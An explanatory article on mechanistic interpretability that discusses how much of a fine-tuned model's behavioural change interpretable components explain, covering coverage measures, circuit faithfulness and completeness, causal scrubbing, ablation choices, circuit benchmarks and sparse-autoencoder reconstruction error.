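# How much of a change in an AI model do interpretable components explain?

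## What does it mean to explain part of a change in a model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, which produces a base model, and then train it further in one or more ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Preference training makes the model more likely to give answers that people, or another model, have rated above the alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and those that score highly, for example by solving a maths problem correctly, become more likely. Many authors call all of these methods "fine-tuning". Any further training changes the model's behaviour, often as the developer intended and sometimes in other ways too.

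Developers choose a model's training procedure but don't specify the internal computations that result. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those computations are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. One branch, model diffing, compares two versions of a model, commonly a base model and a fine-tuned descendant, and looks for the internal parts that account for the difference. Such an explanation names some parts and leaves out many others, so it needs to include a figure for how much of the change the named parts account for.

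### Components and interventions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token the model carries a list of numbers from layer to layer (1,536 of them in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B), and each layer adds its own contribution to the list. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step as

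hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ is the list after layer l, aₗ is the output of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and fₗ is the output of its feed-forward part, which consists of simple units called neurons. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. They call any numbers that the model computes while it runs activations, as opposed to the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

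A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it makes a poor unit of explanation. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations. Each direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list of numbers, and it tends to be active for one recognisable kind of content, such as French text or Python code. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It converts an activation h into a longer list of feature strengths, z = g(W₁h + b₁), nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as h′ = W₂z + b₂. Training sets the W's and b's, and the function g sets negative values to zero. Training penalises the squared distance between h and h′ and the total strength of the active features, so the SAE has to rebuild each activation from a few features. The part it fails to rebuild, h − h′, is its error.

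A component can be a neuron, an attention head, a feature or a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections that carries out one task. Rai and colleagues give the example of a two-head circuit that continues repeated text. Suppose the name Dursley, which the model processes as "D", "urs" and "ley", has appeared once. One head stores the information that "urs" came after "D". When "D" appears again, another head uses this information to raise the probability of "urs".

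Looking at activations shows only what goes along with a behaviour. To find out what causes it, researchers change an activation while the model runs and measure what happens to the output. Ablation takes away a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on some other input. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary for it. Patching copies in the value that a component had in another run, or in another model, and if the behaviour appears, the copied value was sufficient, at least in part, to bring it about. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, or subtracts one, to push the behaviour one way or the other. When the output of interest is the whole set of next-word probabilities, a common yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two such sets P and Q,

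KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log[P(w)/Q(w)]

where the sum runs over all words w. It is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and grows as they move apart.

### The change as the thing to explain

Let B be a number that measures one behaviour, such as the share of requests that a model refuses or its accuracy on a test. The behavioural shift is then

ΔB = B(after) − B(before)

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, with a threshold below which a difference does not count as a shift. As an example, they fine-tuned a model of half a billion parameters on bad medical advice. On 93 prompts about urgent medical situations, the model recommended urgent care 29.0 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 10.8 percent afterwards, a drop of 18.2 points against their threshold of 10. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the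 model in the same way on correct medical advice. Its rate rose to 36.6 percent, an increase that could easily be chance, so the drop in the first model came from the bad advice and not from fine-tuning itself.

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that examining the later model alone to find which components produce its low rate cannot explain the shift, because this cannot separate what the fine-tuning brought about from what the model had all along. They scored how much each word of a sample prompt contributed to the later model's answer, and "headache" scored highest. When they subtracted the earlier model's scores, "mild" had gained the most. Among the twenty features in their SAE whose average activity had changed most, eight had become less active. None of those eight was among the later model's twenty most active features, so someone who studied only that model would have had no reason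 to look at them.

A component can also be essential to a model's present behaviour and have been just as essential before the change. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, compared a base model with three fine-tuned descendants on entity tracking, the task of tracking which thing is where as a text goes on. The base model's circuit for the task persisted in the descendants and did the same job, with some components added. A full description of a fine-tuned model's circuit would therefore largely describe the base model. They note that one task and three descendants do not show how typical this is. But the result fits with earlier findings, which *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reviews, that fine-tuned models stay very close to their pretrained versions in their weights.

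Measuring a component's part in a change requires swapping its old value for its new one, or the reverse, rather than setting it to zero. For example, an attention head that detects dangerous requests might work identically in two versions of a model, even though the later version refuses more often. Zeroing the head in the later version may eliminate the refusals. Giving it its value from the earlier version changes nothing, because the two values are the same. This is the correct result, since the head helps the model refuse but didn't contribute to the increase in refusals.

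### Coverage by adding and by removing

Exchanging values yields two measures of coverage, the share of a shift that the named components reproduce. Coverage by adding starts from the earlier model. Run both versions on the same text, copy the named components' values from the later version into the earlier one at every step, and measure B again:

coverage by adding = [B(before, with new values) − B(before)] / [B(after) − B(before)]

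Coverage by removing starts from the later model and restores the old values:

coverage by removing = [B(after) − B(after, with old values)] / [B(after) − B(before)]

Exchanging a feature's value means changing how strongly its direction is present in the activation and leaving the rest unchanged.

Suppose preference training raises a model's refusal rate on some set of prompts from 20 to 70 percent, and an analyst attributes this 50-point shift to a dozen features. Giving the old model the new values of those features raises its refusal rate to 55 percent. That is 35 of the 50 points, so coverage by adding is 70 percent. Restoring the old values in the new model lowers its refusal rate to 40 percent. That is 30 of the 50 points, so coverage by removing is 60 percent. The residual, the part of the shift that the features do not reproduce, is 30 percent when adding and 40 percent when removing.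 The two coverage figures can differ without either being wrong, because one measures what the features can bring about and the other measures what depends on them. Neither quantity bounds the other, even in the idealised model of *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026).

Both figures can be calculated for the medical case, where Ciaperoni and colleagues patched the whole third-to-last layer. Restoring the old activations there raised the later model's urgent-care rate from 10.8 to 22.6 percent, so coverage by removing is about 65 percent. Putting the new activations into the earlier model lowered its rate to 10.8 percent, which is the entire shift, so coverage by adding is 100 percent. This high coverage provides very little explanation, because the activations at a late layer carry the results of everything the layers below computed. As Ciaperoni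 and colleagues point out, patching the very last layer trivially reproduces the other model's outputs. A coverage figure is useful only if the components are few and specific and somebody can say what they do.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, came closer to that. They studied reasoning models, which write out their steps before they answer. They used small SAEs to sort the sentences of each model's reasoning into between 5 and 15 kinds, then learned a steering direction for each kind in the corresponding base model. As the base model worked through a problem, they added the direction that suited each point in its reasoning. The share of the accuracy gap between the two models that this closed is a form of coverage by adding, with steering directions in place of copied values. On three maths tests, this share averaged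 about 76 percent for four models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. For models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's written solutions, Venhoff and colleagues report 11 percent. (The twelve results for the four such models average nearer 8 percent; the mean is 11 if a fifth model, which had both sorts of training, is included.) The base model did worse with random directions than with no steering, so the learned directions matter.

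Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly taught the models when to use ways of reasoning that the base models already had. But their explanation doesn't cover how the reasoning model picks when to use them. They ran the reasoning model alongside the base model and used it to determine when to steer the base model.

Their individual results run from −8.5 to 107.4 percent. Coverage can be below 0 or above 100 percent because an intervention can push a behaviour the wrong way or overshoot. Coverage also doesn't show how large the shift was. On one of the tests, steering raised the score of the smallest reinforcement-learning pair by 8.9 points, for a coverage of 95 percent, and that of the largest pair by 20.7 points, for a coverage of 60 percent.

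### Three things called "percent explained"

Coverage is a share of the shift in one behaviour. Two other percentages go by much the same name. One is the fraction of variance explained, which concerns activations:

1 − (average squared size of h − h′) / (variance of h)

An SAE that rebuilt every activation perfectly would score 100 percent. The other concerns the gap in next-word probabilities. Take the KL divergence between the later and the earlier model, average it over the positions in a text, and see how much of it disappears when the earlier model receives the new values of the named components. (Faithfulness scores for circuits are different again, since they compare a circuit with the whole of a single model.)

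Variance measures how much the activations move along a direction, but behaviour depends on what the later layers do with that movement. If the features behind a refusal make up 1 percent of the variance in the activations, an SAE that explains 95 percent of it may have missed them altogether. The risk of missing something important is greater when explaining a change, because two versions of a model can have nearly the same activations, and the whole difference between them may lie in the 5 percent that the SAE leaves out.

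*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects measured cases in which a component's share of the variance doesn't match its effect on the model's output. In an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, one part of the activation patterns for various concepts held only 6 to 7 percent of their variance. Swapping that part for the matching part of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the rest of the pattern did so in 5 percent. Braun and colleagues found the opposite at one site in a model, where the direction with the most variance had no effect on the output after the first position in the text. An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) still used 593 features to represent that direction, while an SAE that they trained to preserve the model's output used two.

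The gap in next-word probabilities is closer to behaviour, but it is an average over every position, and a behaviour may depend on only one. In the refusal example, suppose the first word of an answer determines whether the model refuses. If training raises the probability of a refusing first word from 20 to 70 percent, the KL divergence at that position is about 0.58 (with natural logarithms). Suppose the same training also makes the model slightly chattier, which adds 0.05 to the divergence at each of the other 199 words, or 9.95 in all. An explanation of the chattiness alone would then account for about 94 percent of the gap in probabilities and none of the rise in refusals.

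Real training can be just as uneven. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a base model of 32 billion parameters with two versions trained with reinforcement learning, using a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence. One version showed almost no difference from the base model at more than 83 percent of positions, and the other at more than 98 percent. Yet replacing a small fraction of the base model's word choices with the trained model's recovered the gain in accuracy on maths problems, and a similarly small number of swaps in the other direction brought the trained model down to the base model's level. Fine-tuning on examples produced differences at many more positions, so the mismatch between the average difference and the change in behaviour probably depends on the kind of training.

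High coverage of a behaviour implies just as little about the other two percentages. The dozen features that account for 70 percent of the rise in refusals may explain only a small share of the variation in the activations and of the gap in probabilities, because the same training also changed the tone and length of answers to questions that no model would refuse. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about the remainders that SAE studies report as unexplained. Some are shares of activation variance, some are shares of the weighted paths through a circuit, and one is the share of prompts for which the researchers found the explanation unsatisfying. These figures have different denominators, so none can be substituted for another.

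## How is the completeness of an explanation of one behaviour measured?

Researchers first developed a way to score explanations of single models, then adapted it to measure how much of a change an explanation covers. To score an explanation of a single model, they specify a circuit, ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The most common example in later work is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

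The behaviour is indirect-object identification. After a beginning like "When Mary and John got to the shop, John handed a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others pass this information to the name movers, heads that copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output. The name movers then ignore "John" and copy "Mary". Two heads, the negative name movers, instead make "Mary" less likely.

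Wang and colleagues scored the behaviour by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong name. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and a token whose logit is higher by d is e^d times as probable. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

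Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model and F(C) that of the circuit alone. To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. They did the same to the circuit's heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. This removes information about the names while preserving the sentence's grammar.

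Faithfulness is the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which should be small. It was 0.46, or 13 percent of the whole model's score of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 percent of that score. The circuit makes the right name about 22 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with about 35 times for the whole model. But Wang and colleagues never ablated the feed-forward layers, and the model can't do the task without the feed-forward layers after the first. The 87 percent is therefore the score of 26 heads plus all the feed-forward layers, whose role in the task nobody had explained.

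A circuit can be faithful and still leave out components that the model relies on. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. These backup heads normally contribute little, so leaving them out of a circuit barely reduces its faithfulness. Suppose a main head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 3 only if the main head is missing. A circuit with only the main head scores 3, the same as the whole model, so it is perfectly faithful. Removing the main head from both lowers the circuit's score to 0 but leaves the model's at 3.

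The completeness test applies this comparison to every set K of heads in the circuit:

incompleteness score = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit has a small score for every K. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, Wang and colleagues could only sample them. They tried random sets, then whole groups of heads with the same function, and all of these scores were small. Then they built sets one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, and reached 3.09, which is 87 percent of the original logit difference. (Faithfulness is also 87 percent, by coincidence.) So the circuit fails the hardest version of the test. Nobody knows exactly what is missing, because the sets with large scores mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

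How much this failure matters depends on what the explanation is for. On ordinary text no heads are missing, and the circuit describes most of what the attention heads do. But further training could weaken the name movers. The backups might then keep the behaviour going, and an analyst who knew only the faithful circuit could not explain why so little had changed.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backups and the negative name movers. Its gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, but removing random sets or groups of heads easily showed that it was less complete. Someone choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would therefore have picked the less complete circuit.

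Minimality is the requirement that the circuit contain nothing superfluous. For each head v, the analyst looks for a set K of other heads such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a large difference:

minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The set K makes the effects of backup heads measurable. Every head in the circuit had an effect of at least 1 percent of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold. Other published circuits contain more unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that removing 20 percent of the connections from two of them barely affected how well they approximated the model.

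In 2022, it was unclear whether backups existed only in this circuit. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) found a similar effect inside attention heads in every input examined. Ablating either of the two largest attention scores (the weights that a head gives to earlier positions) alone had disproportionately little effect, and ablating both had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects. This happened between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and the data.

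"Completeness" also has other meanings. For integrated gradients, which divides a model's output among its inputs, it means that the shares add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. For attribution graphs, which trace one answer back through features, it is the weighted share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than reconstruction error. A graph could score 95 percent on that measure and still omit every backup component, because it describes a single run in which the backups were inactive.

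### Scores above 1 and near 0

The 87 percent for the indirect-object circuit is a plain ratio of two scores. Later work usually subtracts what remains when everything is ablated:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the measure of the behaviour, C is the circuit, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. The result is 0 if the circuit scores the same as the fully ablated model and 1 if it scores the same as the full model. Subtracting the ablated model's score matters when that model already favours the right answer. If the full model scores 4 and the ablated model 3, a circuit that scores 3.2 reaches 80 percent of the full model's score but has a normalised faithfulness of only 20 percent.

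The result is not limited to values between 0 and 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentence openings that can be read in two ways. After "The guitarist knew the song", a full stop would make the song the thing the guitarist knew, while "was" would make it the start of a new clause. "After the politician signed the bill" is ambiguous in a similar way. Their m was the difference in logits between the continuations that fit the two readings. Their circuits consisted of the SAE features whose removal would change the model's preference the most. In Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, a circuit of 65 features for the politician type of sentence had a faithfulness of 3.48. In the much larger Gemma-2-2b, a circuit of 179 features for the guitarist type scored 0.07. The other two circuits scored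 0.20 and 0.23.

A faithfulness score above 1 is possible because components can have opposite effects. Suppose the features for one reading add 5 to the preference and those for the other subtract 3, for a total of 2. A circuit with all of the first group and a third of the second totals 5 − 1 = 4, so its faithfulness is 4/2 = 2. Hanna and Mueller think their circuit scored 3.48 because it was missing many features that favour the reading most people see first. Opposite effects can also hide omissions. A circuit whose features add 3 and subtract 1 also totals 2, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1, even though it leaves out two fifths of the first group's effect and two thirds of the second's.

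The score of 0.07 has a simpler cause: the circuit was too small. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. Even the published scores are somewhat higher because Hanna and Mueller left all the features in the lowest layers active, whether or not they belonged to the circuit.

Even so, the features they named do affect the behaviour. Pythia's preference between the readings reversed when they switched on the features for grammatical subjects, switched off those for objects and adjusted those that mark the ends of clauses. Doing the same to random features had no effect. A few features can therefore control a behaviour without accounting for most of how the model produces it.

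### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness measures whether the right components were chosen, without testing the description of what they do. If Wang and colleagues had swapped the labels on their groups of heads, the circuit would still have scored 87 percent. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, tests the description too. The analyst draws one diagram of the model's computation and another of the proposed explanation, and states which part of the model corresponds to each step of the explanation. The explanation implies that many activations are interchangeable, and the method swaps them all at once.

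One of Redwood's examples is a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. According to the explanation, two heads check that the string has as many opening as closing brackets and begins with an opening one. A third head checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. Nothing else matters. The procedure is as follows:

1. Pick a string from the data as the reference.
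2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each head that the explanation names, pick another string at random that gives the same result on that head's check, and use the head's activation from that string.
3. For everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant, use activations from a string picked without any such condition.
4. If the explanation also covers how a head arrives at its result, apply steps 2 and 3 to the parts that feed into the head, and so on back to the input.
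5. Compute the output from this mixture, and average the loss (a measure of how wrong the output is) over many reference strings.

If the explanation is right, none of these swaps should do any harm. The score is

performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − normal loss)

where the shuffled loss is what the model gets when its answers are compared with the labels of other strings. A score of 100 percent means that the model did as well as usual, and 0 percent that its answers were no longer connected to the question. As with faithfulness, the figure can fall outside this range.

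The bracket explanation scored 88 percent when it specified how the first two heads get their results, 84 percent when it specified this for the third head instead, and 72 percent when it did both. The score fell because a more detailed explanation permits more swaps. With the most detailed version, a single run combined activations from up to 51 strings. An explanation that specifies very little permits few swaps and can easily score well, so a causal scrubbing percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how specific the explanation was.

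Redwood Research also tested the standard account of the two-head circuit that continues repeated text, the one that completes "Dursley". In a two-layer model, that account recovered only 35 percent of the performance. Redwood then revised it to let the second head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information reach that head from the first layer, and make special allowance for three first-layer heads. The revised account recovered 86 percent. The standard account was partly right but left out most of what made the heads useful in that model.

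An incomplete explanation can still get a high score. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. It can also miss components that suppress a behaviour, like the negative name movers. An explanation that ignores them may overestimate the rest of the circuit enough to offset other gaps. Redwood suggested letting an adversary add whichever details would change the explanation's score the most, but the published tests didn't include this.

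Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, wrote in a later comment on Redwood Research's post that this was partly because it is a nuisance to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad, which he thought they were. He still considered its score the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour has been explained. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. Another commenter pointed out that explanations of toy models had often passed, including one of how a small network does modular arithmetic.

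### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The figure of 87 percent also depends on how Wang and colleagues removed the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two alike. They list six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads, neurons or features
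- whether to ablate a component's output everywhere, only along certain connections to later components (edges), or along whole paths from input to output
- what to put in its place: zeros, noise, an average, or the value from another prompt, which they call resampling
- whether to do this at every position in the text or only at some
- whether to start from a normal prompt and destroy information, or from an altered prompt and restore it
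- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of edges but tested by ablating the whole outputs of heads. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores. When Miller and colleagues also respected the positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 percent, even though this test is the closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed about the model. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, as did using resampled activations instead of averages. Across all combinations of these choices, scores ranged from below 0 to above 100 percent. Scores were similarly sensitive for the docstring circuit, which completes documentation in Python code, and for a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays.

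The score also depended on less obvious details. It rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the averages, and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause than when it came second. The order of averaging and dividing matters too. For example, if the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1, averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89 percent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

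Scores also vary widely between prompts, which the average does not show. Even with the method held fixed, the scores for the middle half of the prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. These extreme scores can occur because the denominator is near zero when the model barely favours one name over the other. The circuit therefore matches the model well on average but badly on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

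To test whether one of these methods is the right one, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a program, so the true mechanism is known. One such model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing the edge's value with zeros destroys this information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Replacing it with the value from another prompt (resampling) changes nothing the model uses, so the edge can be left out. An earlier comparison of three circuit-finding algorithms had searched with resampling or an approximation to it, but had taken the circuit required under zeros as the correct answer, and all three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the answer and made all three algorithms work with edges,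 each recovered it perfectly.

They therefore conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations outside the circuit with zeros removes all their information, so the circuit has to include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name next. Averages over sentences with the same template already supply the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Both behaviours are reasonable to explain, but they have different circuits, so a score is meaningful only together with the method used to measure it, and scores from different papers are rarely comparable. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, was built partly because the code released with each paper tends to have its own fixed ablation, and changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

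Measuring coverage of a change avoids one of these choices, because the replacement value always comes from the other version of the model. An analyst still has to choose the direction of intervention (adding or removing), whether to intervene on outputs or edges, which positions to use, and how to average.

### A benchmark for finding circuits

One way to make scores comparable is to fix the method for everybody. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) does this for four models and a handful of tasks, among them indirect-object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. As Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, explain, each entrant submits nine circuits per task, which contain from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model. The benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit with its value on a matched prompt that has a different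 answer, and computes the normalised faithfulness f at each size. This gives a curve, which two numbers summarise:

CPR = area under the curve = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = area between the curve and 1 = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

where k, the share of the model's edges in the circuit, runs from 0 to 1. A higher CPR (circuit performance ratio) means that the circuits contain more of what helps the model towards the right answer. A lower CMD (circuit–model distance) means that they match the full model more closely. CMD is the relevant one for explaining a behaviour, since a circuit that does three times as well as the model raises CPR and is penalised by CMD.

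The best results in the shared task for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the four models, were these:

| Task | Best CMD (0 is ideal) | CMD of random circuits | Best CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification | 0.01 | 0.74 | 2.39 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.75 | 1.04 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 0.09 | 0.74 | 1.87 |
| School science questions, easy | 0.11 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
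| School science questions, hard | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

No method was best throughout. The strongest were variants of edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if each edge were patched. One team combined the scores of several such methods and did best on CPR. Another discarded edges whose effect changed sign from one sample of data to the next, and did especially well on CMD. More recently, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reported that RelP, a different way of scoring edges, had the best CMD on three of the five tasks for Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two.

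CMD gives little weight to small circuits, so even a score of 0.01 doesn't show that an explanation is nearly complete. If a method's circuits failed entirely at sizes up to 2 percent of the edges and were perfect at every larger size, its CMD would be only about 0.02, because those small sizes take up 2 percent of the range of k. Yet small circuits are the ones a person might be able to understand. The benchmark also doesn't require anyone to say what the components do.

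Different circuits can score well on the two measures for the same behaviour. One entry had both the CPR of 2.39 and a CMD of 0.01 on the indirect-object task in Llama. No single set of circuits could achieve both, because if faithfulness averages 2.39, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.39. The entry must have used one set of edges that more than doubles the model's preference for the right name and another that reproduces that preference.

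A better faithfulness score also may not identify the better of two circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components. They measured faithfulness by the KL divergence between circuit and model on 100 prompts, then checked how often each circuit gave the model's answer on 100 other prompts. Among circuits that four discovery methods had found in pretrained models, the one with the better faithfulness score gave the model's answer less often in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method.

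Those figures are for resampling. The disagreement could be much greater when components are replaced with zeros. Geng and colleagues made variants of the published circuit for one of the tasks, completing a range of years with a year later than the first, by swapping components in and out. The worse variant had the higher faithfulness score in 4.4 percent of pairs under resampling and in 53.4 percent under zeros. In the latter pairs, its success rate was 25.5 points lower on average. Part of this difference comes from how the comparison was designed, because the answers were always checked under resampling, even when faithfulness was measured with zeros. KL divergence also measures something different from how often answers match. In 99 percent of cases, the published indirect-object circuit gives the same answer as GPT-2.

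Geng and colleagues think that ablation partly causes these errors, because replacing everything around a circuit gives its components unfamiliar inputs. A circuit may then score well because it handles those inputs well, rather than because it does what the model normally does. When they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 pairs that faithfulness had persistently misranked, 96 were ranked correctly. They had selected both the pairs and the signals, so this shows that unfamiliar inputs can cause the errors, but not what share of the errors they cause in general.

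## How much of a model's activity do feature dictionaries reconstruct, and what is in the rest?

Hanna and Mueller built their circuits from SAE features, and many explanations of changes between models also use features. Even if such an explanation lists every feature, it covers only what the SAE reconstructs and leaves out the error h − h′. Researchers usually report two scores for how much an SAE reconstructs, and both can be close to 100 percent while a good deal is missing.

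### Variance explained and loss recovered

The fraction of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained is a ratio of squared lengths, so a small fraction can go with a fairly large error. If an SAE explains 96% of the variance and leaves 4% unexplained, its typical error is a fifth as long as the typical activation's distance from the mean. If it explains 75%, the typical error is half as long as that distance.

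Loss recovered concerns the model's output. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define the score as

loss recovered = 1 − [L(h′) − L(h)] / [L(0) − L(h)]

where L(h) is the model's normal loss, L(h′) is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer, and L(0) is its loss when zeros replace the activation. A perfect SAE scores 100 percent and one that always outputs zeros scores 0.

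This baseline makes high scores easy to get. Replacing the residual stream with zeros erases everything the earlier layers computed, so L(0) is very high. Suppose a model's loss is 2 normally, 12 with zeros and 2.2 with the reconstruction. The SAE recovers 98 percent of the loss, even though the model typically gives the correct next token an 18 percent lower probability. Some studies use the average activation as the baseline instead. If that gave a loss of 7, the same SAE would score 96 percent. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores that use different baselines.

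The best-known case is a dictionary that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used 16 million features to reconstruct the activity at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Replacing that activity with the reconstruction raised the model's loss by only 1.8 percent as much as replacing it with zeros, so the dictionary recovered 98.2 percent of the loss by this measure. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its compute. Loss falls slowly as developers add compute, so a rise that is tiny compared with the effect of zeros can still cancel the gain from the last tenfold increase. Gao and colleagues consider the compute figure the more natural measure and mention the 98.2 percent only in a footnote. Neither figure identifies which abilities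 the model lost.

A dictionary can reconstruct a model's activations perfectly without explaining them. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own feature. It would then need only one active feature to reconstruct each activation, but its features would reveal no structure.

### What the error contains

The evidence so far suggests that even a very large dictionary would leave some error, which would mean that the error includes more than features the SAE had no room for. For their GPT-4 dictionaries, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula in which U falls towards a floor as the number of features grows. With 128 active features per token, the formula gives a U of about 0.23 at 16 million features and 0.18 for an unlimited number. They did not know what caused the floor, but suggested that activations may contain something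 like unstructured noise, which no short list of features can describe. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same U.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar floor in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. For dictionaries of n features at one middle layer, their fit was

U = 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

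The formula gives 0.31 for 16,000 features and 0.22 for a million. Getting below 0.20 would take about 16 million features, if the formula holds that far beyond the measured sizes.

They then split the error into two parts. Suppose an SAE has no feature for chess. Whenever a text mentions chess, the activation contains some amount of a fixed chess direction, and about the same amount appears in the error. A linear map, which computes each output as a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, can read off this amount and predict that part of the error. It can't predict errors that depend on the activation in a more complicated way. So they wrote

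h − h′ = (Bh + c) + r

where Bh + c is the best linear prediction of the error and r is the nonlinear remainder. They fitted B and c on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others. Depending on the SAE, the linear map accounted for between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error, averaged over the numbers that make up an activation.

As dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed, the linear part shrank. The nonlinear part stayed at roughly the same share of the activations' variance in the middle layers, across dictionaries whose sizes differed by more than a factor of ten, and fell slightly in some other layers. Engels and colleagues infer that the features still to be learned are mostly in the linear part, with few in the nonlinear part.

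To test this, they took an SAE whose two error parts were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the nonlinear part. Its features were also about 5 percentage points easier for a language model to describe. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from a single original SAE. Shi and colleagues add that a linearly predictable error need not consist of features a person could interpret.

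The nonlinear part of the error also affects the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. They had little success in reducing the nonlinear part. A better method of choosing which features to activate lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Predictions from the SAEs of earlier components accounted for at most about 10 percent of the total error. They conclude that there is room to improve SAEs in ways other than making them larger.

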